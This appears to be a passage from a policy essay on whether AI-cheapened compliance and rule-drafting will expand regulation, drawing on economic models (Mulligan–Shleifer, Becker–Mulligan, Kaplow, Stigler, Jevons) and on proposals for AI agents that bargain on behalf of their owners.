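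The department showed the tool to more than 100 employees in December 2025. The presenter said that Gemini could do 80 to 90 per cent of the writing. One employee recalled that the sample document seemed to lack the text of the regulation, which is the legally binding part. Another said that the department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was unpublished at the time. That claim comes from one unnamed employee, and the department didn't respond to ProPublica's questions.

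Other agencies use AI largely to cut rules. Ascher (2026) notes in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* that the Treasury has reported a tool that picks out regulations to rescind and drafts regulatory documents. At the federal housing department and the consumer finance bureau, staff who disagreed with an AI tool's recommendations about regulations had to justify themselves in writing, according to the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog Notice & Comment. US agencies generally have to draft and publish a new rule to repeal an old one, so easier drafting helps an administration that wants fewer rules as much as one that wants more, and whether the total rises or falls depends on who is in office.

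Nobody can count how many rules AI has written so far. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law at Ohio State University, writes that agencies are using AI to write regulations but do not acknowledge it in specific cases, and that readers may not be able to tell from the text (abstract in Legal Theory Blog, *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026). Even if AI causes a future rise in rule-making, the link will therefore be hard to trace.

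Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, thinks an agency should use only as much AI as its staff have time to review. A lawyer can check whether a model has read one court case correctly, but checking that a rule fits every relevant precedent takes about as much work as redoing the research. The Transportation Department's plan looks reckless by this standard, because the department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since January 2025, including more than 100 lawyers. It could still publish many more rules if its leaders accept less checking, and the phrase "good enough" suggests that they might. Courts could then strike down some of the rules, but firms may have to comply in the meantime.

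### The Clean Air Act as a precedent

Chang cites US air pollution law as a case where regulation grew as compliance became cheaper. Congress passed the Clean Air Act in 1970, and its amendments of 1977 and 1990 tightened standards and covered more pollutants. The 1990 amendments ran to 328 pages and added programmes on acid rain, toxic pollutants and the ozone layer. Pollution control technology improved over the same decades. Chang says regulators responded to falling costs by demanding more, but also writes that the law became more complex "despite, or because of" the technology, which leaves the cause open.

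Cheaper equipment may well have led to stricter rules, and parts of the Clean Air Act are designed to work this way. For toxic pollutants, the 1990 amendments base emission limits for existing plants on what the cleanest plants in the industry already achieve. When leading plants install better filters, regulators can set stricter limits for the rest.

The rules may also have led to the equipment that made compliance cheap, as with the car emission standards that Rozenshtein cited in objecting to the automatability trigger.

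A third possibility is that demand for clean air drove both. Scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer in 1985, five years before Congress added its programme to protect the layer. An alarming discovery like that can prompt both new laws and a search for cheaper substitutes.

Timing would help distinguish these explanations. If cheap technology caused the rules, standards should have tightened soonest for pollutants whose control became cheaper for unrelated reasons, such as another industry inventing a filter for its own use. If the rules caused the technology, costs should have fallen mainly after each new standard. Chang cites histories that document the growth of air pollution law but doesn't make this comparison.

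Chang's explanation fits poorly with the Clean Air Act's national air-quality standards. In 2001 the Supreme Court held in *Whitman v. American Trucking Associations* that the Environmental Protection Agency may not consider cost when it sets them. Cheaper compliance therefore could not lawfully be the agency's reason for tightening the standards, though it may have reduced industry's opposition.

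Even if cheap technology did cause some of the rules, the history of air pollution law is weak evidence of whether cheaper reporting leads to more reporting. A better filter lowers the cost of cutting pollution, so a stricter limit becomes worth considering. AI mostly lowers administrative costs. If the furniture maker's solvent report takes a minute instead of a day, the agency may ask for it every week, but removing another kilogram of solvent from the air costs as much as before.

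### More rules may be worth having

If Chang is right and rules multiply, the public could still gain, because a rule that was not worth its cost before AI may be worth it afterwards. Chang's conclusion supports this: "When we become more efficient at something valuable, we do more of it." Chang is writing about legal services, but the sentence applies equally to valuable rules.

Suppose a rule costs firms $100 million a year in paperwork and prevents $150 million of harm. AI cuts the cost to $28 million, and the legislature adds four more rules that each cost $28 million.

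| Rules | Total cost ($ million) | Total benefit ($ million) | Net benefit ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, before AI | 100 | 150 | 50 |
| 1, with AI | 28 | 150 | 122 |
| 5, if each new rule prevents $40 million of harm | 140 | 310 | 170 |
| 5, if each new rule prevents $20 million of harm | 140 | 230 | 90 |

With five rules, firms spend more on compliance than they did before AI, which is a backfire. Yet if each new rule prevents $40 million of harm, the public is $48 million better off than if the legislature had added nothing. At $100 million each, those rules would not have been worth passing. If each new rule prevents only $20 million of harm, the legislature has wasted some of the saving, but the public is still better off than before AI. The public would be worse off than before AI only if each new rule prevented less than $10 million of harm. Counting rules, or even hours, cannot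 distinguish these cases.

This is the best reply to Chang, but it assumes somebody compares the costs and benefits honestly. An agency that can draft a rule in 20 minutes can draft the justification just as quickly, and Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, warns that AI may give agencies better-looking justifications without better decisions. The reply also treats each rule separately. Going from ten rules to twenty raises the number of pairs that could conflict from 45 to 190, so a rule that is worth having on its own may cost more than it appears to once a firm has to reconcile it with the others.

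The estimate also has to include people who don't use AI. If firms that account for a quarter of the work still do it by hand, each new rule costs $46 million instead of $28 million, and a rule that prevents $40 million of harm is no longer worth having.

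## The case that AI will improve coordination itself

Some rules exist because people who interfere with one another cannot easily make a deal. A town bans noise after eight in the evening partly because no workshop will negotiate with every household in earshot. If AI made negotiation nearly effortless, the town might not need the ban.

The idea comes from the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that if bargaining cost nothing, people could settle such conflicts privately. Suppose the furniture maker earns an extra $300 a month by running its saws in the evening, and the woman next door would pay up to $500 a month for quiet. If the law allows the noise, she can pay the firm $400 a month to stop, which leaves each of them $100 better off. If the law gives her a right to quiet, the firm would have to offer her at least $500 a month to run the saws, which is more than the $300 it would earn.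 The evenings are quiet under either law, but she has to pay for the quiet if the law allows the noise.

To make the deal, the two have to find out what each wants, agree on terms and check that the saws stay off. Economists call the cost of these steps transaction costs. If they exceed $200 a month, no deal is worth making, and whether there is noise depends only on the law.

Bargaining gets harder as more people are involved. If the same $500 value of quiet is split evenly among 40 households, it is worth $12.50 to each. At $10 per household, negotiation costs $400, twice what a deal would gain. Software that negotiates for 10 cents per household cuts the total to $4, but it doesn't prevent free-riding. Every household gets the quiet whether or not it pays, so each has a reason to claim that the saws don't bother it. If 17 households do so, the other 23 can raise at most $287.50, which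 is too little to stop the saws.

### Krier's personal agents

Seb Krier, in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, proposes giving everyone an AI agent that bargains with millions of other agents based on its owner's preferences. Krier leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity. In one of his examples, a family whose child has asthma wants fewer diesel fumes in its street, so its agent sets a price for lorries to use it. A delivery lorry's agent works out whether to pay the residents or take another route. If a neighbour in labour needs a clear road to the hospital, the agents drop their prices at once.

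Krier would use such deals in place of many uniform rules, including sugar taxes, smoking bans and blanket bans on emissions. When he lived in London, his neighbourhood closed its roads to cars at certain times, which annoyed taxi drivers and shopkeepers. Under his scheme, a taxi driver could pay to drive through.

Under Krier's proposal, courts would enforce the agents' contracts, and the state would still define property rights, punish crime and protect constitutional rights. It would also have to prevent catastrophes, because nobody can bargain with someone who wants to release a pathogen. Democratic politics would decide who starts with which right. Krier accepts that this choice affects the outcome as well as who pays. If the woman next door could not spare $300 a month, the saws would run under the first law but not the second. He suggests public vouchers so that poor people can afford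 agents. He also suggests equal votes instead of payments on matters such as a neighbourhood's character, although a vote that binds everyone would again produce a local rule.

Krier's answer to people who hold out for an absurd price is less convincing. When a developer wanted to build, the homeowners would form a club, and each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept. The software would turn these figures into one take-it-or-leave-it offer, with the same payment for everyone. He thinks homeowners would then do best to answer honestly, because an inflated figure could make the deal fail and wouldn't raise the payment.

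Paying every owner the same amount fails if all of them have to agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $1,000 each and the tenth wants $5,000. The common payment has to be $5,000, so the developer must find $50,000, although the owners' true minimums add up to only $14,000. A developer with $40,000 to spend would abandon a project that could have left everyone better off. A developer with $80,000 to spend would still accept if the tenth owner claimed to need $8,000, so that owner can gain by exaggerating.

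As further remedies, Krier proposes that owners pay a regular tax on whatever value they claim, and that a group that blocks a project compensate the people who lose out when it is blocked. At a tax rate of 1 per cent, claiming $10 million would cost $100,000 a year, which should discourage bluffing. But few owners would volunteer for such a tax, so a legislature would have to impose it, and every homeowner would have to file a valuation.

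The furniture maker might still have to keep its records. If the neighbours' agents charge for solvent vapour, they need a figure for the workshop's emissions, and somebody has to vouch for it. Most of the administrative cost could remain even if the emissions limit disappeared.

Krier also admits that no outside authority can enforce a bargain against the state itself. He hopes that public records of agents' deals and automated audits would make abuse harder to hide. In an earlier paper, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) warned that very capable AI could push a society towards a state that watches and controls everyone, or towards one too weak to govern private actors with AI of their own. A network of agents that hold data on what everybody wants would greatly help the first kind of state, so much depends on the privacy technology that Krier expects to protect the data.

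The idea has some official backing. Obadia (2026), in a programme thesis for ARIA, a British government research agency, writes that AI is already "collapsing" transaction costs. Obadia also commented on Krier's essay, so their views are not quite independent. Cosmos Institute's *Coasean bargaining in the real world* describes an experiment, partly inspired by Krier, in which AI helps people at a gathering find others with common interests, propose dinners and negotiate community decisions. Dinners are an easy place to start because a bad bargain over one does little harm, unlike a bargain that disturbs people's sleep or lowers the value of their homes.

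### Cheap negotiation and crowded markets

Economists who study digital markets expect a similar fall in costs but are less sure that everyone will gain. In *The Coasean Singularity?*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) think AI agents could very cheaply compare prices, negotiate, write contracts and check that people keep to them. An agent can also bargain with many parties at once and doesn't get tired, so it could start negotiating for a holiday rental eighteen months ahead.

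Agents could also make better matching methods practical. Economists have known since 1962 how to match two groups, such as workers and employers, so that no pair would rather have each other than the partners they got. The method requires each participant to rank the options, and few people will rank a thousand jobs. An agent that knew a person's tastes could do the ranking for them.

An agent may not act in its user's interest. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that people bring with them from "bowling-shoe" agents, which a platform lends to its customers as a bowling alley lends shoes. A platform's agent may work better on its own site but steer customers towards what the platform wants to sell. Krier expects competition to drive out disloyal agents because switching will take almost no effort or expense. That seems optimistic when an agent has spent five years learning its user's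 habits, unless the user can transfer that knowledge to a rival agent.

Another reason for caution is that the internet largely failed to eliminate price differences between sellers, although many economists predicted it would by making prices easy to compare. Shahidi and colleagues think sellers may respond to capable AI agents by making their prices harder to compare.

They also warn of congestion. If 1,000 people each apply for five of 100 jobs, an employer reads an average of 50 applications per job. If AI agents write 50 applications for each person, the employer reads 500 to hire one person and has less idea who really wants the job. Each applicant is still acting sensibly, because they would be worse off applying for only a few jobs while others apply everywhere. Broughel expects a similar problem with public comments on proposed rules.

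Shahidi and colleagues expect platforms to respond by making some actions costly again, for example by charging people to post. Cloudflare, which manages traffic for websites, already lets site owners charge AI agents that read their pages. Such charges can work well, but they are also rules, even if a company writes them instead of a legislature.

Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, would intervene earlier, when people choose and configure their agents. They want these choices to be mediated for everyone's benefit, because how well an agent does depends on the agents it meets. If one household gets a ruthless negotiating agent, its neighbours may feel they need one too, and all of them could end up with worse deals than if they had kept milder agents.

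### An experiment with barter

Alex Imas and Rohit Krishnan tested whether AI agents can coordinate without shared institutions. They gave each agent one good and the goal of getting another. The agents took turns over several rounds, each taking one action per round, and an agent succeeded if it ended up with its target good.

At first the agents could only barter. Very small groups managed well, but in groups of 8 to 12, fewer than half of the trades succeeded. Barter is hard because the agent holding what you want has to want what you have. If wants are random, the chance of that in a group of twelve is about one in twelve, and otherwise the agents have to arrange a chain of trades. The number of pairs that might need to talk also grows quickly, from 28 among 8 agents to 66 among 12 and 4,950 among 100.

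Imas and Krishnan then tried three remedies:

- A central planner that could see what everyone had and wanted improved the results only slightly.
- IOUs, which let an agent take a good now and owe something in return, also helped little. The agents never began to use the IOUs as money, although the models could explain in conversation why that would be sensible.
- An exchange with money, where agents posted bids and offers, brought success to 100 per cent. The work grew only in proportion to the number of agents, and with eight of them the exchange received 23 messages and sent 23.

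The planner probably did poorly more because of the models' limitations than because the problem was hard. Every agent got what it wanted on the exchange, so a complete solution existed, and a short conventional program with the same information could have found it. Newer models might well do better at planning, and perhaps at barter too. The exchange was also an easy test, because it ran without friction and prices never changed in the eight-agent run. The experiment therefore shows that agents can use a working market, but it hardly tests whether they can discover the right price.

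Quiet evenings would be harder to trade than these goods because the 40 households have to buy their quiet together, whereas an agent on the exchange could buy what it wanted without asking anyone else to contribute. Imas and Krishnan note that deals among several parties could become complex far faster than deals between pairs.

They conclude that people need to build institutions for an economy of agents, including marketplaces and systems for identity, payments, pricing and reputation. This fits the reactor licensing projections by Dave and colleagues, in which a shared protocol saved more time and money than separate agents could. The need for these institutions also limits how far Krier's scheme could reduce the number of rules. Agents might replace a hundred local noise limits, but only after someone had set common standards for how they identify themselves and pay one another.

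### A bureaucracy that understands more

Nick Caputo, a law professor at Johns Hopkins University, expects AI to improve government offices rather than replace their rules with private deals. In an essay that Broughel quotes, he defines bureaucracy as "society's system for perceiving, reasoning, deciding, and remembering at scale". He thinks AI can improve each of these functions and that bureaucracy may grow as a result.

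Caputo (2026) gives the longer argument in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*. No official can know everything that bears on a decision, so agencies divide the work. At the US Environmental Protection Agency, for example, a scientist models how fine particles spread, and a lawyer works out what the statute allows. Neither fully understands the other's part, so the agency spends time on meetings and memos. Judges, members of Congress and the public understand even less. The law therefore makes agencies keep records and give reasons, which outsiders can check without being scientists.

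These requirements have piled up over the decades. When the agency recently revised its air-quality standard for fine particles, it took three years to change one number, had to process 700,000 comments and introduced the rule with 200 pages of explanation. Caputo thinks that AI could translate the technical parts into plain language, identify the assumptions that matter and let outsiders question a huge record cheaply. Government could then do complicated things without becoming impossible to oversee.

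The gains look most likely in routine decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies for a disability benefit, because the criteria are fairly clear and an agency can check a sample of cases to estimate the error rate. Setting an air-quality standard is harder because it combines disputed science, economics and law. A model presumably can't settle disagreements about values, such as how much economic disruption to accept for lower emissions, which Caputo says science cannot settle either.

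US agencies have reported 3,611 uses of AI, 445 of them "high-impact". Caputo would require agencies to keep a dossier on each system that affects their decisions, recording its purpose, tests and versions. If a model update effectively changed a rule, the agency would have to go through a public process again. Courts would defer to agencies that had audited their AI properly.

These are new requirements, but Caputo expects them to reduce procedure overall because one evaluation can serve many decisions. A dossier that takes 2,000 hours adds about a minute per claim if it covers 100,000 benefit claims, but if an agency builds a system for a single air-quality standard, all 2,000 hours are spent on that one rule. So the saving is likely to be largest for routine claims.

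### What officials want

Broughel, an economist, agrees with Caputo that the millions of private negotiations Krier describes could not replace shared formal rules. But he thinks Caputo's account of how agencies turn information into decisions leaves out what officials are trying to achieve. If officials' incentives stay the same, better tools will help them do more of what they already do.

An official deciding whether the furniture maker may use a new varnish will be blamed if the workshop catches fire, but not if the permit arrives six months late. An AI model that reviews every study on the varnish could help the official decide in a day, but it could just as easily produce twenty more questions for the firm to answer.

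Broughel also doubts that AI can show outsiders how an agency really decides. Caputo's hope depends on agencies publishing the reasons they acted on, but Broughel regards the public process as largely a formality. However, he cites a GAO survey of 52 programme offices, almost all of which said that public comments had led to at least some substantive changes in their final rules. Officials might exaggerate how well they listen, but the survey suggests that the formal process affects some decisions.

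In a note published with Broughel's article, Caputo replies that AI might change the incentives too, because Congress, the courts and the public could use it to oversee agencies directly. An official who expects someone to read all 200 pages has more reason to get them right. Caputo grants that greater capability may not bring more accountability and the law will probably have to change as well.

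The reply is plausible for mistakes that show up in the record. A judge's clerk could ask a model which assumption drives the agency's estimate of lives saved, and whether the cited studies support it. The reply is weaker when the real reason for a decision was never recorded, for example because it was given in a phone call, since no tool can find it in the file. Decisions made by software may be easier to check in this respect, because an auditor can rerun a benefits model with one fact changed and see whether the answer changes, which nobody can do with an official's memory. Caputo regards such checks on the substance of decisions as more speculative than the rest of his plan.

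Overseers also need the will and the power to act on what they find. Schneier on Security's *Are We Ready to Be Governed by Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) describes AI as strengthening any judge, legislator or agency that uses it. If all of them have equally good tools, the agency may still know more than its overseers. The law can change incentives more directly. In June 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that Congress may not shield the heads of expert agencies from dismissal by the president. This gives those officials a strong reason to please the president, whatever software they use.

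Easier oversight could also produce a rebound. Caputo describes how well-funded opponents of a rule already flood the record with studies and objections so that they can later sue over whatever the agency failed to answer. Agencies respond by writing more and taking longer. With AI, any opponent could search a 200-page document for weak points in an afternoon, and the agency might respond by writing 400 pages. Caputo's plan for courts to defer to audited systems might limit this where AI made the decision, because a challenger would have to find fault with the audit. Agencies would still have an incentive to add pages where officials only used AI to help them write.

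## Whether compliance costs hold rule-makers back

Chang assumes that the cost of compliance limits how much legislatures and agencies regulate, and that AI would lift this limit. For decades, economists have studied what limits the amount of regulation, but they have mostly looked at other costs, such as what a government spends on administering a rule or what a tax costs the people who pay it. Some of their results apply to paperwork better than others.

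### What a rule costs the government

Mulligan and Shleifer (2005), in *The Extent of the Market and the Supply of Regulation*, begin with the government's own costs. Somebody has to draft a rule, win votes for it and set up an office to run it, and much of this costs the same whether the rule affects ten people or ten million. A government therefore regulates an activity only when enough people take part in it. In their model, it makes a rule for a given type of dispute if

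N × f × (b − c) > F

Here N is the population, f is the number of such disputes per person, b is the political value per dispute of having a rule, c is what each dispute costs the government once the rule exists, and F is the fixed cost. Political value means value to people with influence, so a rule can pass this test and still be bad for the public.

For example, a rule on varnish solvents might cost a state $100,000 a year, however many workshops it has. The benefit might be $500 a year per workshop, after the cost of inspections. The state then needs 200 workshops to justify the rule. If AI halves the fixed cost, it needs only 100, so smaller states will adopt the rule too, and large states will start to regulate rarer activities.

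Mulligan and Shleifer tested the prediction about population by measuring the statutes of 37 US states in kilobytes, each roughly a page of text. The totals ranged from 20,922 to 132,862 kilobytes. On average, a state with twice the population has 24 per cent more law. Controlling for income, land area, the number of lawyers and the age of the state makes little difference. Among the 17 most populous states, the figure is 38 per cent, close to the 41 per cent that the model predicts if a few types of dispute are very common and most are rare.

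Illinois has twice the population of Indiana and 40 per cent more law. Some of the extra text covers matters that Indiana does not regulate, such as peepholes in apartment doors. The rest covers the same matters in more detail. For example, both states ban animal fights, but Indiana's ban takes about 2 pages and Illinois's takes 11.

Bailey, Broughel and McLaughlin (2020), in *Larger Polities Are More Regulated*, repeated the test in 46 states, using agency regulations instead of statutes and counting the restrictive words in them. Without controls, a state with twice the population has on average 25 per cent more restrictions. With all of Mulligan and Shleifer's controls, the figure falls to 16 per cent and is only marginally significant, perhaps because 46 states are too few to separate the effects of ten variables.

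Comparisons between countries fit this pattern less well. The United States has roughly ten times Canada's population and ten times as many federal restrictions, a much faster rise with population than among the states. Australia has fewer people than Canada but nearly twice as many federal restrictions. In Mulligan and Shleifer's sample of 71 countries, those with twice the population have, on average, only about 7 per cent more steps to start a business. Legal tradition matters far more, since countries with English common law have about half as many steps as similar countries with civil law. Larger countries also seem more likely to have a military draft, but that difference disappears in a smaller sample of richer and more democratic countries.

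Mulligan and Shleifer think that legal tradition matters because it affects the cost of adding a rule. Revolutionary France, for example, built an administration that reached every village, so Napoleon could run conscription through existing offices. If they are right, an agency that has built an AI system to handle one report may be able to demand another at little extra cost. But legal tradition may matter simply because civil-law countries favor regulation more.

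The pattern among US states has other possible explanations. Bailey and colleagues suggest that larger populations may have more pollution and other harms to third parties, or that people who lose from a rule may find it harder to organize when there are more of them. If so, cheaper rule-making would not necessarily bring more rules.

The spread of laws between states gives some support to the fixed-cost explanation. On average, the ten smallest states licensed occupations about five years after the ten largest. The smallest states averaged 0.3 million people and the largest 4.6 million, so the small states could not have caught up in population in that time. They probably acted because they could now copy a law that another state had already written and tried. But national trade associations may also have carried the same proposal from one state to the next, so the timing is not conclusive.

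If the model is right, halving the fixed cost should add roughly 24 per cent to the law, the same as doubling the population, because the two enter the formula only as a ratio. Cutting the fixed cost by 90 per cent would roughly double the law. But the fixed cost includes the political bargaining needed to pass a rule, which AI may do little to speed up. If drafting and office work make up a fifth of the fixed cost and AI eliminates all of that work, the law would grow by about 7 per cent.

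Mulligan and Shleifer were surprised to find that income had no significant effect on how much a state regulates. They suggest that richer states gain more from regulation but also have to pay their officials more, and that the two effects cancel out. AI could upset this balance by doing some of the officials' work, and rich states would then regulate more than they do now.

All of this concerns the cost of making and enforcing rules. The formula has no term for what firms spend on compliance. That spending could matter only by lowering b, the political value of the rule, and it would do so only if firms can make politicians care about it.

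### Why wasteful taxes meet more resistance

Becker and Mulligan (2003), in *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government*, explain how the people who bear a cost can restrain a government. A tax costs people more than the money they hand over. They may also turn down overtime because the tax makes it not worth their while, or spend a weekend finding receipts. Economists call this extra loss a deadweight cost. For one more dollar of tax,

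taxpayer's loss = $1 + deadweight cost

Taxpayers will spend more on lobbying against a tax when they lose more from it. If the deadweight cost is 40 cents for every dollar the government raises, they lose $1.40 per dollar raised. A reform that cuts the deadweight cost to 10 cents reduces their loss by 21 per cent, and they spend less on lobbying. The people who receive the money want it as much as before, so taxes and spending rise.

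A firm's loss from a rule is the substantive cost plus the administrative cost. If the solvent rule costs the furniture maker $100 in filters and $40 in paperwork, and AI cuts the paperwork cost by 72 per cent, the firm's loss falls from $140 to about $111. The firm then has 21 per cent less to gain from fighting the rule. If the rule only requires a report, it has 72 per cent less to gain. The model therefore predicts that cheaper compliance will mainly bring more reporting requirements, with much less effect on rules that require expensive equipment.

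In a chapter of Hall and Khoo's *Essays on Government Growth* (2021), Becker and Mulligan extend the model to regulation and conclude that more efficient regulation leads to more regulation. If firms spend a single lobbying budget on fighting both taxes and rules, cheaper rules can also lead to higher taxes. In the model, firms fight rules that harm them even when the public would gain more than the firms lose, so governments tend to make too few such rules unless the people who benefit are unusually powerful. Weaker resistance would bring some rules that should already exist.

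Little in the American record suggests that cheaper regulation made government grow. Total government spending rose from 6.6 per cent of national output in 1902 to 34 per cent in 1990. Becker and Mulligan use admittedly crude measures of regulation, such as pages of federal law and the number of federal employees, and find that it also grew over the century but more slowly than taxes. Its growth slowed in the 1980s, and on some measures regulation declined, while taxes kept rising. They know of no single theory that explains this. Their preferred explanation for the long-run trends is the growing political power of people who receive government benefits, especially the elderly.

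The evidence on taxes is stronger, though economists dispute it. Becker and Mulligan found, in a broad sample of countries between 1973 and 1990, that governments were larger where taxes had a wide base and fairly flat rates, which usually make a tax less wasteful. NBER's *More Efficient Tax Systems Lead to Bigger Government* (1999) gives the American payroll tax as an example. The tax began at 2 per cent in the 1930s, and Congress raised it 21 times, to about 15 per cent.

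Caminada (1999), in *Efficiënte belastingen, grote overheid?*, a short Dutch critique, was unconvinced. The data covered 83 countries, but some of the measures of inefficient taxation were indirect, such as the share of workers in farming. Another used tax rates from 1984, before many rich countries reformed their tax systems. Caminada also suggested that causation could run the other way, because a large public sector may keep its support only while red tape stays within limits. Becker and Mulligan wrote in their 1998 draft that their evidence suggested spending did not determine the tax structure. The abstract of the published *Deadweight Costs and the Size of Government* says only that causation does not run solely from spending to the tax structure.

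### A test with withheld taxes

A better test comes from a change in how US states collected income tax. Under withholding, employers deduct the tax from wages and send it to the government, which makes the tax harder to evade. Most states with an income tax adopted withholding between 1948 and 1987. Because they did so in different years, *Are efficient taxes responsible for big government?* (Dušek, 2006) could compare states that had just adopted it with states that had not.

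Withholding increased income tax collections by about 24 per cent at unchanged tax rates. Total tax revenue rose by 8 per cent, but Dušek attributes at most half of this to more efficient collection and the rest to a demand for more spending, which also led states to adopt withholding. Bagchi and Dušek's later *Tax Withholding and the Size of Government* (2023) likewise found that states raised their tax rates as they introduced withholding, which suggests that many adopted it because they needed money.

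Dušek estimates that withholding explains only about 9 per cent of the growth in state income taxes over the period. This suggests that Milton Friedman blamed withholding too much for the growth of government. He had helped introduce it at the federal level during the Second World War, and later regretted building "machinery that would make possible a government" he thought too large.

The main effect was that states relied more on the income tax and less on other taxes than they otherwise would have. Regulators could respond to cheap reporting in the same way, by asking for monthly reports instead of sending inspectors. Paperwork would then increase even if the total amount of regulation hardly changed.

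Taxes also differ from paperwork because they raise money. Almost any group can use more public money, so somebody is always pressing for a higher tax. A solvent report is useful to the environmental office, the neighbours and perhaps an insurer, but few people would campaign to receive it twice as often. The pressure for more paperwork is therefore probably weaker than the pressure for more revenue.

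### Costs that people stop noticing

The effort of paying a tax may restrain governments by reminding people that the tax exists. According to NBER's *Hidden Taxes Are Easier to Raise*, record keeping and filing cost American taxpayers about 10 cents for every dollar of income tax they pay. Many policymakers believe this effort makes taxes harder to raise.

In *E-ZTAX*, Finkelstein tested the idea on road tolls. Drivers who pay electronically are much less aware of the toll than drivers who pay cash. Finkelstein estimates that, in the long run, electronic collection made tolls 20 to 40 per cent higher than they would otherwise have been. Toll increases also depended less on the timing of elections after the switch.

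If AI files the furniture maker's reports in the background, the owner may no longer know how many there are. The firm would then stop complaining, and a legislature that responds only to complaints would have less reason to hold back. However, the owner loses very little by overlooking an automated report, unlike a driver who overlooks a higher toll but still pays it. The larger risk is overlooking a requirement that later proves expensive, such as a report that an inspector can use to demand a new filter.

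### How much detail a rule should have

Louis Kaplow's *A Model of the Optimal Complexity of Legal Rules* (1995) gives a reason to welcome some growth in the law. A detailed rule can treat different cases differently, which controls behaviour better, but people have to spend more to learn it and courts have to spend more to apply it. A legislature should keep adding detail as long as

extra harm prevented > extra cost of learning and applying the rule

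When AI lowers the cost on the right, the best rule becomes more detailed.

A solvent rule could set one limit for all varnishes or separate limits for several categories. In the table below, each extra category prevents less harm than the one before. Each category costs all firms and officials together $40,000 a year before AI and $11,200 with it, 72 per cent less.

| Categories | Harm prevented ($) | Net benefit before AI ($) | Net benefit with AI ($) |
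|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90,000 | 50,000 | 78,800 |
| 2 | 140,000 | 60,000 | 117,600 |
| 3 | 170,000 | 50,000 | 136,400 |
| 4 | 188,000 | 28,000 | 143,200 |
| 5 | 198,000 | −2,000 | 142,000 |
| 6 | 203,000 | −37,000 | 135,800 |

The best number of categories rises from two to four, which makes the rule twice as detailed. The cost of learning and applying the rule still falls, from $80,000 to $44,800.

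Modest mistakes also do little damage. A legislature that goes too far and writes six categories still does much better than the best it could have done before AI. If categories beyond the sixth prevent no further harm, it would have to write thirteen to leave the public worse off than under the old two-category rule.

If a quarter of the work still costs as much as before because some firms don't use AI, only three categories are worth having. In Kaplow's model, people also choose whether to learn the details before they act. If learning costs too much, they guess, and the extra detail no longer improves what they do. The furniture maker might buy the same varnish for every job and hope it complies.

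Kaplow's model describes what a legislature ought to do and gives little indication of whether a real one would stop at four categories. Still, it means that if rules grew longer after compliance costs fell, the added length alone would not be evidence of waste.

### When firms want the rule to be expensive

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries with political power often ask for rules that keep rivals out. For these firms, an expensive rule can be more attractive than a cheap one. An established firm gains from the rule if two conditions hold:

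- compliance costs more than a newcomer could expect to earn;
- the established firm would lose more to the newcomer than it spends on compliance.

Say the furniture maker would lose $50,000 a year to a new workshop, whose owner expects a profit of $15,000 before compliance costs. If compliance costs each firm $20,000, the workshop doesn't open, and the furniture maker is $30,000 better off than without the rule. If AI cuts the cost to $16,000, the workshop still doesn't open, and the furniture maker's gain rises to $34,000. If AI cuts the cost to $5,600, the workshop opens, and the furniture maker pays to comply with a rule that no longer keeps the workshop out.

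A small fall in compliance costs can make established firms more eager for regulation, while a large fall can turn them against it. Stigler's theory could therefore predict more rules while AI does only part of the compliance work.

Once compliance is cheap for everybody, established firms may ask for barriers that AI cannot lower. A licence that requires two years of training keeps people out however little it costs to apply. Firms could also ask for a rule that only a certified human may sign a solvent report, and describe it as a safeguard against AI errors. Some of these rules would be sensible, which makes the self-interested ones harder to spot.

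Stigler tested his theory on the licensing of 37 occupations in 48 states. An occupation's share of the workforce poorly predicted when a state licensed it. When Mulligan and Shleifer reanalysed the data, they found that a state with twice the population introduced licences about a year and a half earlier. This suggests that the government's own costs mattered as well as the industry's wishes. It doesn't refute Stigler, because an industry might want licensing for years before a state is large enough to justify running it.

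### Coal, energy and roads

The Jevons paradox comes from William Stanley Jevons's 1865 book *The Coal Question*. James Watt's improved steam engine needed less coal for the same work. As Chang recounts, this made steam power affordable in industries that had never used it, and coal consumption rose even per person, though many people had expected Britain to burn less. Jevons warned that Britain was using up its reserves and faced a choice between "brief greatness and longer continued mediocrity".

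Later studies of energy have mostly found a weaker effect. The range of 20 to 40 per cent that Chang cites for the direct responses of consumers and firms comes from a 2016 review by Kenneth Gillingham, David Rapson and Gernot Wagner. In a 2007 report for the UK Energy Research Centre, Steve Sorrell concluded that large rebounds may be common but full backfire is probably rare.

Part of the reason is that people run out of uses for the energy. A household with a better boiler may heat the spare bedroom, but it has only so many rooms. In 1865, steam power could still spread to whole industries. Rule-making could resemble either case, because legislatures have plenty of subjects left to regulate but a limited number of days to vote.

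A second source of rebound is that people may spend the money they save on other things that use energy, such as a flight. A firm that saves on compliance has no corresponding reason to buy more of it. But it may grow or launch a new product and so come under rules that did not apply to it before, which would add to its compliance work without any new rule.

Roads come closer to a full rebound. Gilles Duranton and Matthew Turner found that traffic on urban interstate highways in the United States rises almost one for one with the length of road, while traffic on other roads also rises a lot but by less than the new capacity. Another study that Chang cites found that a new lane fills to the old level of congestion within about five years.

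The main price of a trip on a busy road is time. A new lane shortens the delay, so people make trips that were not worth the wait before, and traffic grows until the delay is about as long as it used to be. Rule-makers would behave in the same way if they kept adding rules until firms complained as loudly as before. The number of rules would then be

number of rules = hours of work that firms will tolerate ÷ hours per rule

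In the earlier example of the 100-hour rule, this gives about 3.6 times as many rules and a rebound of exactly 100 per cent. A regulatory budget that caps hours would allow the same growth as compliance took less time, but a cap on the number of rules would not. British Columbia used this second kind of limit to cut its regulations by about 36 per cent, according to Coffey and McLaughlin's *Regulation and Economic Growth*.

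No good evidence shows that firms have a fixed tolerance for compliance work. Their tolerance may also depend on more than the hours the work takes. A firm might accept many automated reports without complaint but object strongly to one more meeting with an inspector, because it still has to send someone.

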